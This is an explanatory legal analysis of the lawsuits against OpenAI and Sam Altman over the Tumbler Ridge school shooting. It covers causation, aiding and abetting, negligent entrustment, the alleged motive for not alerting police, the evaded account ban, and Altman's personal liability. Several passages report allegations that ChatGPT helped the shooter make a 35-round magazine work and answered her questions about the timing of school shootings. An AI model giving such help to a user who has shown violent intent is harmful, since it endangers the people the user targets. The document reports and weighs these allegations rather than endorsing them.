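Practical help may be easier to prove. ABC News reported that the gun part ChatGPT allegedly helped her fix was a 3D-printed 35-round magazine, and that the plaintiffs say the advice was meant to let her fill it completely. Canada limits magazines for most semi-automatic rifles to five rounds, so she may not have been able to buy a working 35-round magazine in a shop. If ballistic evidence shows that she used this magazine and that it would have failed without the advice, the plaintiffs could physically connect a particular reply to the attack.

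Even then, each plaintiff would have to connect the help to their own loss. A family might have to show that their child would have survived if the shooter had needed to reload sooner. The size of the magazine may have made no difference to a teacher who suffered psychological harm from being in the building.

The final chat, about when school shootings happen, is shocking but may have contributed little to the attack. The shooter asked about this on the day of the attack, when she had probably already decided to carry it out. The chat would matter more if she changed her plans because of the answer.

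In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a California appeals court was reluctant to blame a technology company for a user's decision. A driver in Texas was using Apple's video-calling app when he hit a family's car, killing a five-year-old girl. Her parents argued that Apple should have built the iPhone to block video calls while driving. The court dismissed the case, partly because it thought the phone's design was too remotely connected to the crash.

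OpenAI can argue that the shooter's decision to kill was further removed from its product's design than a driver's decision to make a call was from the design of Apple's app. The plaintiffs can answer that Apple's app did not discuss the crash with the driver in advance or help him prepare for it. That distinction is good for the alleged help with the magazine but weaker for the violent stories, where the plaintiffs still have to prove that reading them made the shooter more likely to kill.

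### The conspiracy charge in Washington state

US prosecutors say another person helped the shooter much more directly. They accuse Melody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham charged under the name James Cody Bryant, of conspiring with the shooter. The law makes it a crime to conspire in the United States to murder people abroad if one of the conspirators acts there to further the plan. The maximum sentence is life in prison.

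Bryant and the shooter exchanged nearly 74,000 messages on Discord, a chat platform, between August 2025 and the attack, or roughly 400 a day. Investigators say Bryant gave the shooter advice and sent money for shoes and for a lighter to use in making a bomb. After killing her mother and half-brother, the shooter told Bryant that she could not start the car. Bryant told her how, and the shooter drove to the school. These details come from WGAU's *For the 2nd time, a judge has declined to release US resident* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report.

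Bryant's lawyers say the lighter was not for an explosive, and that she did not know the shooter was on her way to attack a school and thought she was "basically a decent person" who would not act on her violent thoughts. According to News Made Clear's *Melody Bryant seeks release in US case over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), they argue that Bryant listened without judging because she hoped this would delay or prevent violence. The shooter once told her, "Without you I'd have done it way sooner." Prosecutors accept that Bryant sometimes tried to talk the shooter out of it, but say that does not excuse the help she gave.

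A grand jury indicted Bryant in October, meaning it found probable cause for the charge (The Canadian Press, *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant*, 2026). She pleaded not guilty. On 7 December, Judge Kymberly Evanson refused to release her before the trial, which is due to start in December 2027 (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders Tumbler Ridge co-accused to remain in custody*, 2026).

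OpenAI could try to blame Bryant, who was allegedly in touch with the shooter every day during the months when OpenAI says the shooter was using ChatGPT much less. If a jury assigned some of the fault to Bryant, OpenAI could owe less for non-financial harm. But Bryant's alleged role would not clear OpenAI, because an attack can have several substantial causes.

It also affects the argument based on the June 2025 decision, because the messages began in August and Bryant's influence therefore mostly came after OpenAI had decided not to call the police. The plaintiffs can argue that a referral would have reached the shooter before she had this support. OpenAI can argue that nobody reviewing her chats in June could have considered a friendship that had barely begun, if at all.

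Bryant's defence could help OpenAI in another way. If someone who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the shooter did not expect her to attack anyone, OpenAI's reviewers had less chance of predicting it. But Bryant has an obvious reason to deny expecting an attack, and the prosecutors dispute that denial.

At the December hearing, a prosecutor said that Bryant "could have stopped these murders". The families make a similar claim about OpenAI, but the prosecutor's claim requires fewer assumptions. According to the government, Bryant knew that two people were dead and that the killer was leaving in a car. If Bryant had called the police then, they would have known whom to look for and that the killer had already killed two people. OpenAI's reviewers, by contrast, had a set of chats eight months before the shooting.

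Lawyers in the San Francisco cases will want those 74,000 messages, which may show what the shooter said to a friend about ChatGPT. Bryant can refuse to answer their questions while the criminal case is open, because the US Constitution protects her from being forced to incriminate herself.

### Did OpenAI aid and abet the attack?

The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of actively helping the shooter. For this claim, they must prove that OpenAI substantially helped and that it had actual knowledge, not just suspicion. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court held that a bank can be liable for assisting a wrong only if it actually knew about that specific wrong, not just that its customers were doing something improper.

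The US Supreme Court took a narrow view of aiding and abetting in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Early on January 1, 2017, a gunman working for the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. American relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal antiterrorism law. They said the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, but failed to remove enough of its accounts and recommended its posts to users.

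The justices unanimously ruled for the companies. They reasoned that aiding and abetting requires conscious participation in the wrong, and that the companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user. Their recommendation algorithms matched posts to people regardless of content. The plaintiffs had also shown almost no connection between the platforms and the attack. Under the court's approach, the more help a defendant gives, the less proof of knowledge may be needed to hold it liable, and vice versa.

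*Taamneh* interprets a federal statute, so Corley does not have to follow it on a state-law claim. But the justices drew on the same common-law principles that California uses, and she would probably find their reasoning persuasive.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) defeats any claim that OpenAI aided the shooter just by staying silent. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to treat a platform's failure to remove terrorists as participation in terrorism, and failing to call the police is a similar omission. The court applied the same reasoning in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), where Mexico accused American gun manufacturers of tolerating dealers who sold to traffickers. It found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers took part in those sales.

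ChatGPT's alleged assistance differs from Twitter's in *Taamneh* because ChatGPT wrote its answers for one user, about her own plans. If it helped her make a gun magazine work, that assistance was specific and possibly connected to the attack. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs therefore have a much better case on assistance than the family in *Taamneh* did.

Their difficulty is showing that OpenAI knew it was helping the shooter. Its employees read her chats in June 2025, and the company responded by closing her account. Most of the help ChatGPT allegedly gave her came afterwards, through a second account that OpenAI says it did not know about, and the employees who allegedly knew about the danger were not alerted to that help.

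Courts could close this gap by treating what she told ChatGPT as OpenAI's knowledge, but that would greatly extend the law. They usually attribute to a company what its employees and other agents know, and a language model is neither. California's new rule prevents defendants from blaming harm on an AI's autonomous actions, but a plaintiff still has to prove what the company knew.

Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, but usually only if the defendant suspected the specific fact and took steps not to confirm it. Missing a returning user because of a poor detection system is carelessness. The plaintiffs would need more, such as an internal message showing that OpenAI suspected this user had come back and chose not to look. Discovery might turn up such a message, but nothing like it is public.

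The RCMP does not appear to have treated OpenAI as a suspect. According to CFJC Today, a constable wrote in the force's March 2026 application for the company's records that, as far as he knew, OpenAI was not under investigation. His statement has limited weight because civil liability is easier to prove than a crime, and because he wrote it before most of the chats became public.

### Negligent entrustment

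Negligent entrustment means giving something to a person who is likely to use it dangerously, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's supreme court applied the rule to a shop that sold a rifle to a heavily intoxicated man, who used it to shoot his former girlfriend. The shop could be liable despite the buyer's crime, because the danger that he would misuse the rifle was the reason not to sell it to him.

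This count requires less knowledge than aiding and abetting. Under section 390 of the Restatement, the supplier must know or have "reason to know" that the person is dangerous. Someone has reason to know a fact if they already have information from which a sensible person would infer it, and they do not have to look for more. Some California decisions about cars use the looser phrase "should have known", but in *Flores v. Enterprise Rent-A-Car* (2010) an appeals court held that a rental company did not have to search a customer's driving record before renting them a car.

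The shooter's first account does not fit this theory well. OpenAI could say that it gave her access before learning she might be dangerous, and then took the access away. The plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI had good reason to act earlier.

The second account fits better, because by then OpenAI had banned her for violating its policies on violence. The dispute would be about whether OpenAI had reason to know the new user was the same person. A gun shop that bans a customer has a much weaker defense if he comes back under the same name and the assistant does not check the list than if he comes back with false papers.

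OpenAI has not publicly explained how the two accounts were connected. If she used the same name, telephone number or payment card for both, the company already had the information it needed to link them. It found the second account quickly after police named her, which suggests that something in its records tied the account to her. But searching for a known name is much easier than recognising her among hundreds of millions of users. She also allegedly told ChatGPT about the ban, but whether that gave OpenAI reason to know that a banned user had returned depends on whether telling the chatbot counts as telling the company.

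Even if the plaintiffs prove that OpenAI had reason to know, it has two other arguments. The Restatement rule covers a "chattel", meaning a physical, movable object, and ChatGPT is software that OpenAI runs on its own computers. ChatGPT also didn't injure anyone directly, as a car or a rifle does, because the shooter used guns that OpenAI did not supply. A court could extend the rule to software, especially software that helps someone repair a weapon. But the plaintiffs can already make the same complaint more simply, through an ordinary negligence claim that OpenAI should have done more to keep a user it had banned for violence from coming back.

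## Did OpenAI keep quiet to hide how often users discuss violence?

The plaintiffs say OpenAI's leaders had a commercial reason not to call the police in June 2025, because regular reports to the police would have shown how many people discuss violence with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies this, and no internal document that would settle the question is public. The plaintiffs can win on negligence without proving a motive, because a well-meant decision can still be careless. But proving this motive would help them claim punitive damages.

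### The alleged motive, step by step

The plaintiffs' argument has these steps:

1. Reporting the shooter would have set a precedent, and OpenAI would have had to report every similar user.
2. Those reports would have revealed how much violent conversation takes place on ChatGPT.
3. That would have endangered OpenAI's plan to sell shares on the stock market at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) reports that the April suits already contained the allegations about the volume of violent conversations and the stock market listing. One of those complaints cites the Wall Street Journal's February article as a source on the company's internal discussions. That article is evidence that staff debated calling the police, but not of why the company decided against it.

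The first step is only partly convincing. OpenAI already had a threshold for referring users to the police in June 2025. But by the company's account, reporting someone who showed no sign of imminent violence would have been new. That could well have set a precedent, because reviewers would have cited it in the next doubtful case, and so would lawyers for anyone hurt by a user OpenAI had not reported.

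However, Reuters reports that one complaint alleges the safety team found the threat both credible and imminent. Bond quoted a passage from the complaints that describes the threat only as "credible". If the team found both, the shooter met OpenAI's threshold at the time, and reporting her would not have set a precedent. That would weaken the first step of the plaintiffs' argument, but it would weaken OpenAI's defence of its decision more.

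The second step has a gap, because reports to the police are not public. The RCMP would have learned about one teenager in British Columbia, and no police force would have seen the worldwide total. That total would have become public only if OpenAI published it, an employee leaked it, or a court or legislature demanded it. OpenAI already publishes how many reports of child sexual abuse material it makes, about 75,000 in the first half of 2025. That number does not seem to have frightened investors, although US law requires those reports.

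The dates weaken the third step. In June 2025 OpenAI was a private company worth about $300 billion, and its nonprofit structure made a listing difficult. News reports of a possible listing at up to $1 trillion appeared in late October 2025, just after OpenAI restructured. The plaintiffs can answer that executives plan a listing long before the press hears of it, and that OpenAI needed to keep investors happy in June anyway. Both points are true, but they apply to most technology companies that are raising money, so they do little to explain why OpenAI made this decision.

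Corley may still let the plaintiffs try to prove the motive. In *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), a woman acquitted of murder sued a detective who she said had intimidated a defence witness. The Ninth Circuit let her make allegations on information and belief because the detective had the relevant facts. OpenAI likewise has the facts about its own reasons, though a plaintiff still needs enough known facts to make the allegation plausible.

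### Chris Lehane and the global affairs team

In April the plaintiffs alleged that Altman and other leaders had overruled the safety team. The September suits allege more specifically that the global affairs team, which handles OpenAI's public relations, public policy and political relationships, overruled the investigations team's recommendation to call the police. Chris Lehane, who leads that team and is not a defendant, is a political strategist who worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later for Airbnb.

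Deidre Rushlow, who teaches seventh grade at the school, alleges in her complaint "on information and belief" that the decision was made "by Lehane himself, or by someone in his chain of command", and that Altman ratified it. The "or" suggests the plaintiffs do not know who decided. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), the plaintiffs in the September suits allege that if OpenAI considered the risk of deaths at all, it treated them as "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand".

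Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a statement to Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in "our original referral decision" or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said the investigations team and the legal department report to him, set the standards for reporting users, and apply them to difficult cases. He also denied that political or public relations factors played any part, and said it was "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions do not put safety first.

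Kwon's denial is strong on the points it covers. Reporting lines are easy to check, so misdescribing them would be a foolish risk. But a team can influence a decision without managing the people who make it, and Kwon did not say who made the final decision in June 2025 or whether anyone else from global affairs took part in the discussion. His denial that public relations mattered would rule out that kind of influence, but it is a claim about other people's reasons and is harder to check. Kwon also runs the teams he is defending.

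Lehane's job makes the allegation easy to believe but does not prove it. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* cites an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that he leads the company's policy team, and describes OpenAI as having become much more aggressive towards its critics during his time there. Neither point shows that he took part in a discussion about one user's account.

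Tim Marple, a former member of the investigations team, told Bond that the only people examining AI companies' safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". That conflict of interest exists whether or not Lehane was involved. But Marple worked on the team in 2024, so his comment is not evidence about what happened in June 2025.

### Was the shooter "banned", and did she "evade" anything?

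The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public after the attack. They say OpenAI falsely described the shooter as "banned", when it had only deactivated one account and she was free to open another. They say the claim that she "evaded" safeguards to return was also false, because there was little to evade and OpenAI itself tells people how to come back.

OpenAI's help pages give this accusation some support. In *Why Was My OpenAI Account Deactivated?*, OpenAI used "account bans" and "deactivation" interchangeably, listed violence among the reasons, and included a section on how to prevent "future deactivations". That heading makes sense only if the reader will have an account again, but the reader could regain one by winning an appeal. The page does not explain how to open a new account.

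On a different page, *Can you reactivate my deleted account?*, OpenAI told readers that they could open a new account by waiting 30 days and reusing their e-mail address, or immediately by using another one. The other address could be a sub-address, such as jane+new@example.com, which delivers mail to the same inbox as the original. An older version gave nearly the same tip, said that OpenAI would treat the sub-address as unique, and allowed up to three accounts per phone number. The plaintiffs quote a support e-mail with similar advice.

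OpenAI wrote this page for people who had deleted their own accounts, not for people it had banned. But a user banned for violent content could easily have thought the advice applied to them, because the page showed an error message for accounts that had been "deleted or deactivated" and said that "deactivated/deleted accounts are not recoverable" shortly before explaining how to sign up again. This version probably dates from around the time of the shooter's ban, since it mentions recent legal developments affecting data retention, and in May 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep users' chats.

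OpenAI has since made the difference between deleted and deactivated accounts clearer. OpenAI's *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion* tells users who did not delete their account to look for an e-mail about a policy issue, and says that waiting 30 days will not restore a deactivated account. Another help page, *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted*, says people can reuse an e-mail address only if they fully deleted the old account. By November 2026 OpenAI distinguished between warnings, temporary safety suspensions and permanent closures, and listed "facilitating violence" as a reason for closure. None of these changes shows whether OpenAI could recognise a banned person who signed up with a new address.

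Whether "banned" was false depends on whether OpenAI said it had banned the account or the user. In the February letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had decided to "shut down a ChatGPT account" and that "the account was banned". That is literally true. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* also refers to banning "your account". But most people who read that a company has banned someone would assume the person is no longer welcome, and OpenAI has encouraged that reading. The day before the April suits, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) said the company aims to revoke an offender's access to its services, which may include banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop new ones.

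The "evaded" accusation has a weaker basis in the letter. O'Leary wrote that the shooter had used a second account despite OpenAI's system for detecting banned users, and promised to do more to prevent "attempts to evade our safeguards", but she did not directly say that the shooter had evaded anything. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), a Canadian Press report, paraphrased this as the shooter having "somehow evaded" the system. The wording is the reporter's, though it is a fair reading of what the letter implies.

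The word "evade" could still be misleading, depending on how the shooter registered, which OpenAI has not explained. If she only entered a different e-mail address, the word suggests that she registered through ingenuity, when the company had failed to stop her.

### What the unfair competition count adds

The complaints include a count under section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, known as the Unfair Competition Law. Despite the name, the plaintiff does not have to be a competitor. The law covers any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Fraudulent" here means likely to deceive the public, which is easier to prove than ordinary fraud.

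This count lets the plaintiffs challenge OpenAI's general business practices, including how it describes its bans, as well as its treatment of one user. It also gives them a legal basis for the court order they want. It would not bring them much money, because a private plaintiff cannot get damages under it and can recover only what the defendant took from them. A judge decides the claim without a jury.

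The plaintiffs will have trouble showing that they are entitled to bring this claim. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), buyers of locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." met that test because they said they would not have bought the locks if they had known about the foreign parts. The Tumbler Ridge families bought nothing from OpenAI. They have lost money, on funerals for example, but those losses came from a shooting, not a misleading statement.

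The deception claim is harder to make because OpenAI made the statements about the ban and the second account in February 2026, after the attack, so they cannot have contributed to it. A plaintiff who sues over deception under this law usually must have relied on the deception, and a family that first heard the claim of a ban after their child's death did not lose money by believing it.

The plaintiffs' case fits the "unfair" part of the law better. They could argue that it was unfair to let public relations staff overrule safety specialists, if that happened, or to close violent users' accounts while making it easy for them to return. These practices came before the attack, and the claim doesn't require anyone to have relied on them. But California's appeals courts disagree about how to define unfairness. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether it conflicts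 with a policy already found in legislation. The second approach would favour OpenAI, since no comparable statute required it to report the shooter.

If Corley dismissed this count, the plaintiffs would lose little financially, because they could still use the alleged concealment to argue for punitive damages on their other claims.

### The figures OpenAI has published

OpenAI has published one figure on referrals, in a post of 30 October 2026 that said it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the post gives no breakdown, so readers can't tell how many concerned threats to other people, or how many went to Canadian police. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no baseline either. Without figures for earlier quarters,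 nobody outside the company knows whether 200 is an increase.

Two hundred referrals in a quarter is about two a day. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that is roughly one referral for every four million of them. The number of referrals depends on where OpenAI sets its threshold, so a low number does not mean that violent conversations are rare. OpenAI could receive millions of violent messages and still report only 200 people.

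The plaintiffs say OpenAI wanted to hide how many conversations involve violence, and the company has still not published that number. It also has not said how many accounts its systems flag for violence, how many of those a person reviews, or how many it bans. Its April statement on community safety describes each of these stages but gives no numbers.

OpenAI could probably estimate how often users discuss violence, since it counted ChatGPT's refusals in the shooter's chats, as Bot Mutiny reported. In October 2025 it also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The suicide estimate is evidence against the alleged motive, because a company determined to hide alarming statistics would not have published it. But OpenAI published it two months after Adam Raine's parents sued over his suicide,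 when the company was under pressure on that subject. It was under no such public pressure over violence in June 2025.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). The report will cover violence prevention and how well the company's safeguards work, but only for the second half of 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026). It will therefore not show how many people OpenAI was reporting when it decided not to report the shooter.

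### The records that could prove or refute the motive

If the cases reach discovery, the plaintiffs can ask for these records:

- The review file on the first account. It should show what the investigations team recommended, who answered, and what reason they gave.
- Messages about the account between the investigators, the legal department, global affairs and Altman. They could confirm or refute Kwon's denial.
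- The rules on who had to approve a referral in June 2025.
- Other referral decisions from the first half of 2025. If OpenAI had already reported users with similar chats, the argument about precedent would collapse. If its investigators had repeatedly recommended referrals and executives had repeatedly refused, it would look much stronger.
- Internal counts of violent conversations, and any presentation of them to executives, directors or investors. Executives who had never seen such numbers are unlikely to have been trying to hide them.
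- Documents about the looser referral criteria that OpenAI adopted before the attack. If executives were afraid of making more referrals, these should explain why they soon chose a rule that would produce more.

The last of these could help OpenAI most, because the company loosened the criteria when it was under no pressure from lawsuits or newspapers over this case. A company planning to keep referrals low would be unlikely to do that, unless it changed the written rule and kept refusing in practice.

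OpenAI may withhold some of these documents as confidential legal advice, since Kwon says the legal department helps to set and apply the referral standards. California strongly protects communications between a company and its lawyers, and federal courts apply that law when the claims come from state law. But a business decision isn't protected just because a lawyer read about it. OpenAI could probably withhold a message about whether it was allowed to call the RCMP, but probably not one about how the call would look to investors.

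## Why is Sam Altman a defendant in his own name?

The April and September suits name Altman as a defendant alongside OpenAI, and so does the province's suit (The News International, *OpenAI, Sam Altman sued over Tumbler Ridge school shooting*, 2026). Maya Gebala's case is titled *M.G. v. Altman* because her lawyers listed him as the first defendant.

To hold Altman liable, the plaintiffs have to show that he personally took part in something wrongful or carelessly failed to deal with a danger he controlled, not just that he runs the company. If they can't, Corley could dismiss the claims against him and let the claims against OpenAI continue.

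### When a company officer is personally liable

A company is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if no executive knew about them. If a junior reviewer carelessly cleared a dangerous account, OpenAI might have to pay, but Altman would not, because the reviewer works for OpenAI and not for him.

The leading California case on officers and directors is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). Frances T. owned a home in a Los Angeles condominium complex that was going through a crime wave. After a burglary she asked for better outdoor lighting, and when nothing happened she installed her own. The board of directors ordered her to remove it. She cut the power to the new lights, but her old outside lights were on the same circuit, so her home was dark. That night an intruder raped and robbed her.

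The state's supreme court let her sue the directors as well as the association. It held that directors and officers can be personally liable for an injury in either of these situations:

- they specifically authorised, directed or took part in the wrongful conduct;
- they knew, or reasonably should have known, that something hazardous under their control could injure the plaintiff, and carelessly failed to act.

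The plaintiff must also show that a sensible person who knew what the director knew would have acted differently. The business judgment rule discourages courts from second-guessing honest business decisions, but the directors could not rely on it because it does not excuse carelessness that injures outsiders.

*Frances T.* helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs because it also concerned violence by someone other than the defendants. But the directors in that case knew about the crime wave and had given the victim an order that made her less safe. No public evidence shows that Altman had heard of the shooter before the Tumbler Ridge attack.

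The province's negligence claim against Altman has an extra problem because the province is suing mainly over its costs. In *United States Liability Insurance v. Haidinger-Hayes* (1970), the same court refused to hold the president of an insurance agency personally liable for carelessness that had cost an insurer money. The judges in *Frances T.* distinguished that case because Frances T. had suffered physical harm, but the province's claim looks more like the insurer's.

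### What the complaints say Altman did

The plaintiffs accuse Altman of rushing out GPT-4o, setting OpenAI's policy on violent content, and overruling or approving the decision not to call the RCMP.

The plaintiffs say Altman sped up the launch of GPT-4o at the expense of safety steps. OpenAI released the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported, relying partly on unnamed employees, that OpenAI had squeezed its safety testing into about a week to meet a date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The employees may have seen the rush first-hand, but that does not establish that Altman ordered it. The hurried tests also concerned catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The plaintiffs would have to show that more time would have revealed how ChatGPT responds to a teenager's violent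 fantasies. They would also have to show that the shooter was still using GPT-4o when ChatGPT gave the replies they quote.

The allegation about content policy has better evidence, because some of it comes from Altman. In a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson, he said he was accountable for decisions about how ChatGPT behaves and could overrule them. In a post on teenagers' safety that month, he said OpenAI wanted to "treat our adult users like adults". He wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager even as fiction.

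The post is first-hand evidence that Altman was involved in deciding what ChatGPT would write. It isn't evidence that he made the change the plaintiffs date to May 2024, and in it he promised stricter treatment for teenagers like the shooter. Having the power to overrule a policy is also different from directing it. The plaintiffs might do better to rely on the second situation in *Frances T.* and argue that Altman controlled ChatGPT and knew its safeguards could fail.

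The allegation about who decided not to alert the police has changed. In the April suits, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI's leaders overruled the investigations team and argued that the risk was not "imminent", according to CNN's *Families of Tumbler Ridge Shooting Victims Sue OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). In the September suits, the plaintiffs allege that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman "ratified" it. They also allege that Lehane and Altman generally approve decisions about police referrals, Bond reported.

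Ratifying is a weaker accusation than overruling, because it means accepting someone else's decision. It can still be enough to make an officer personally liable. In *PMC v. Kadisha* (2000), a case about stolen trade secrets, a California appeals court said that an officer can take part in a wrong by knowingly approving it. The date of Altman's approval would matter a great deal. If he approved the decision in June 2025, while OpenAI could still have called the police, he helped keep the company silent. His approval can't have caused anything if he first heard about the decision after the attack.

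The plaintiffs make this allegation only on information and belief. The Washington Examiner's *Parents sue OpenAI over Canadian school shooting by transgender suspect* (2026) reports that two parents alleged in one of the April complaints that OpenAI employees leaked the story to the Wall Street Journal because they "could no longer stomach the company's silence". If that is right, some people who know what happened may be willing to testify. But the leak concerned a debate among about a dozen employees, and the plaintiffs would still need evidence connecting Altman to the outcome.

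Jason Kwon's denial that Lehane was involved also leaves open whether the decision reached Altman, because Kwon does not mention Altman in the passages Bond quotes. But if the investigators report to Kwon, as he says, there was at least one executive between the reviewers and Altman, which makes it more plausible that the decision never reached Altman.

### The letter to Tumbler Ridge

Altman apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April 2026, more than two months after the attack. After the Journal's report in February, Eby had said that OpenAI had an opportunity to prevent the shooting (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Altman later met Eby and Darryl Krakowka, the mayor of Tumbler Ridge, and promised to write an apology, according to a CBC report quoted by Currier (2026) in *OpenAI's Sam Altman writes apology to community of Tumbler Ridge*. The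 letter followed a month later, according to CJDC-TV's *OpenAI CEO sends apology letter to Tumbler Ridge*. In the letter, Altman said he had waited because the community needed time to grieve.

OpenAI gave the letter to a local news site, Tumbler RidgeLines (2026), which published it in full on 24 April. paNOW's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman ‘deeply sorry’ over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that Eby shared it on social media the same day.

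Most of the published extracts express sympathy. Altman wrote that he could not imagine anything worse than losing a child. More important for the lawsuits, he said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account OpenAI had banned in June (Newton, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian community*). He added that an apology was necessary "to recognize the harm and irreversible loss" the town had suffered.

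In that sentence, Altman admitted that OpenAI did not call the police and implied that he wished it had. He referred only to the first account, and he avoided saying who made the decision by writing "we". Fortune reported that an OpenAI spokesperson declined to add anything to the letter.

Eby agreed that the apology was necessary but called it "grossly insufficient for the devastation done to the families", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman formally apologized to Tumbler Ridge for failing to alert police* (2026). Cia Edmonds, Maya Gebala's mother, wrote in a statement that the Washington Examiner quoted, "Tumbler Ridge sees your 'apology,' Sam. We do not accept it." She called the letter "soulless". Maya was still in hospital when the family sued in San Francisco, five days after the letter appeared.

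### Could the plaintiffs use the letter as evidence?

The plaintiffs could probably use Altman's letter as evidence against him in San Francisco, because the federal rules of evidence usually admit a party's own statement against that party. The letter could also be evidence against OpenAI, because Altman wrote it as chief executive. The rule excluding offers to settle a disputed claim probably wouldn't keep the letter out. Maya's family had already sued in Canada when Altman wrote it, but he did not offer them anything in return for dropping their case.

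Section 1160 of California's Evidence Code excludes expressions of sympathy after an accident from evidence, but not statements of fault. Under it, a judge might exclude Altman's condolences and still have to decide whether the sentence about the police admits fault. Corley is unlikely to apply the section, because federal courts normally follow federal rules of evidence even when state law governs the claims, and the federal rules have no equivalent.

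British Columbia protects apologies much more strongly. Under its Apology Act of 2006, a court cannot treat an apology as an admission of fault or allow it as evidence of fault, even if the person who made it accepted blame. If OpenAI persuades Corley that the cases belong in British Columbia, the plaintiffs will probably be unable to use the letter as evidence of fault.

They would not lose much. O'Leary had already made the same admission in the February letter, along with a more damaging one about OpenAI's referral criteria. Altman's regret does not prove that OpenAI was careless, since people can be sorry about a reasonable decision that turned out terribly. It is even weaker evidence against him personally, because a chief executive might apologise for a company decision he knew nothing about at the time.

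Jurors could hear "deeply sorry" as a confession, so the letter might affect them more than its content justifies. OpenAI could ask Corley to exclude it under a rule that lets judges keep out evidence if its unfair effect would substantially outweigh its value as evidence.

### What the plaintiffs gain by naming Altman

Naming Altman makes it easier to get his testimony. The plaintiffs could try to question him even if OpenAI were the only defendant, but federal judges often protect senior executives from questioning unless they have first-hand knowledge that lower-ranking employees lack. That protection is harder to justify for someone accused of taking part in the wrongdoing. A defendant must also answer written questions under oath and admit or deny specific facts when asked. The plaintiffs could therefore ask Altman whether he knew about the first account before 10 February 2026.

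Altman is a billionaire, but his wealth adds little to what the plaintiffs could collect because OpenAI has far more money. Companies also usually cover their officers' legal costs and any ordinary damages. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, allows this if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving the company's interests.

Punitive damages are a greater personal risk. California does not let insurers pay them, and a jury finding that Altman acted with malice would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that he acted in good faith. Juries also consider a defendant's wealth in setting punitive damages, so the plaintiffs could seek details of his finances. Even a small chance of punitive damages might make Altman more willing to settle, and he can influence whether OpenAI settles too.

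The allegation that Altman approved the decision would help the plaintiffs even if he were not a defendant. Under California's statute, a company can owe punitive damages for a wrong that someone senior "ratified", the verb the plaintiffs use in the September suits. If they prove that Altman ratified the decision, they will overcome one of the main obstacles to a punitive award against OpenAI.

### What Altman's lawyers have argued

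Altman's public defence has so far been much the same as OpenAI's. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he joined the request to seal the shooter's chats, which Corley largely refused. The motion to dismiss refers to "defendants" in its passage about therapists, so the argument that there was no duty to warn seems to cover him too. Press reports on the motions do not describe a separate argument that he took no part in the alleged wrongs. He may not need one yet, because a ruling that OpenAI owed the victims no duty would almost certainly also end the negligence claim against him over not warning the police.

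If that argument fails, his lawyers could cite a useful ruling from the same federal district. In a trademark dispute between OpenAI and a company called Open Artificial Intelligence, Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims against Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman but let the infringement claim against OpenAI continue. She refused to credit allegations that the other side made on information and belief without supporting facts, according to Courthouse News' *Trademark infringement case against OpenAI can proceed*. She also said that Altman's alleged influence did not show that he took part. The remaining allegations were that he had received an e-mail, attended one meeting and later shown interest in buying the other company's intellectual property.

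The ruling does not bind Corley, and trademark law has its own test for officers. But the allegation that Altman ratified the referral decision has a similar weakness. The plaintiffs can rely on *Soo Park* again, because only OpenAI and Altman know what he was told. The claim that Altman routinely approves referrals would help if the plaintiffs can say how they know.

Of the claims against Altman personally, aiding and abetting is the easiest to dismiss. The plaintiffs must show that he himself knew about the shooter's plans, and it would not be enough that the reviewers knew or that ChatGPT had the information. Strict product liability is also a weak claim against him, since it normally applies to the businesses that make and sell a product. The negligence claims have a better chance, especially the one about content policy, where the plaintiffs can quote Altman himself.

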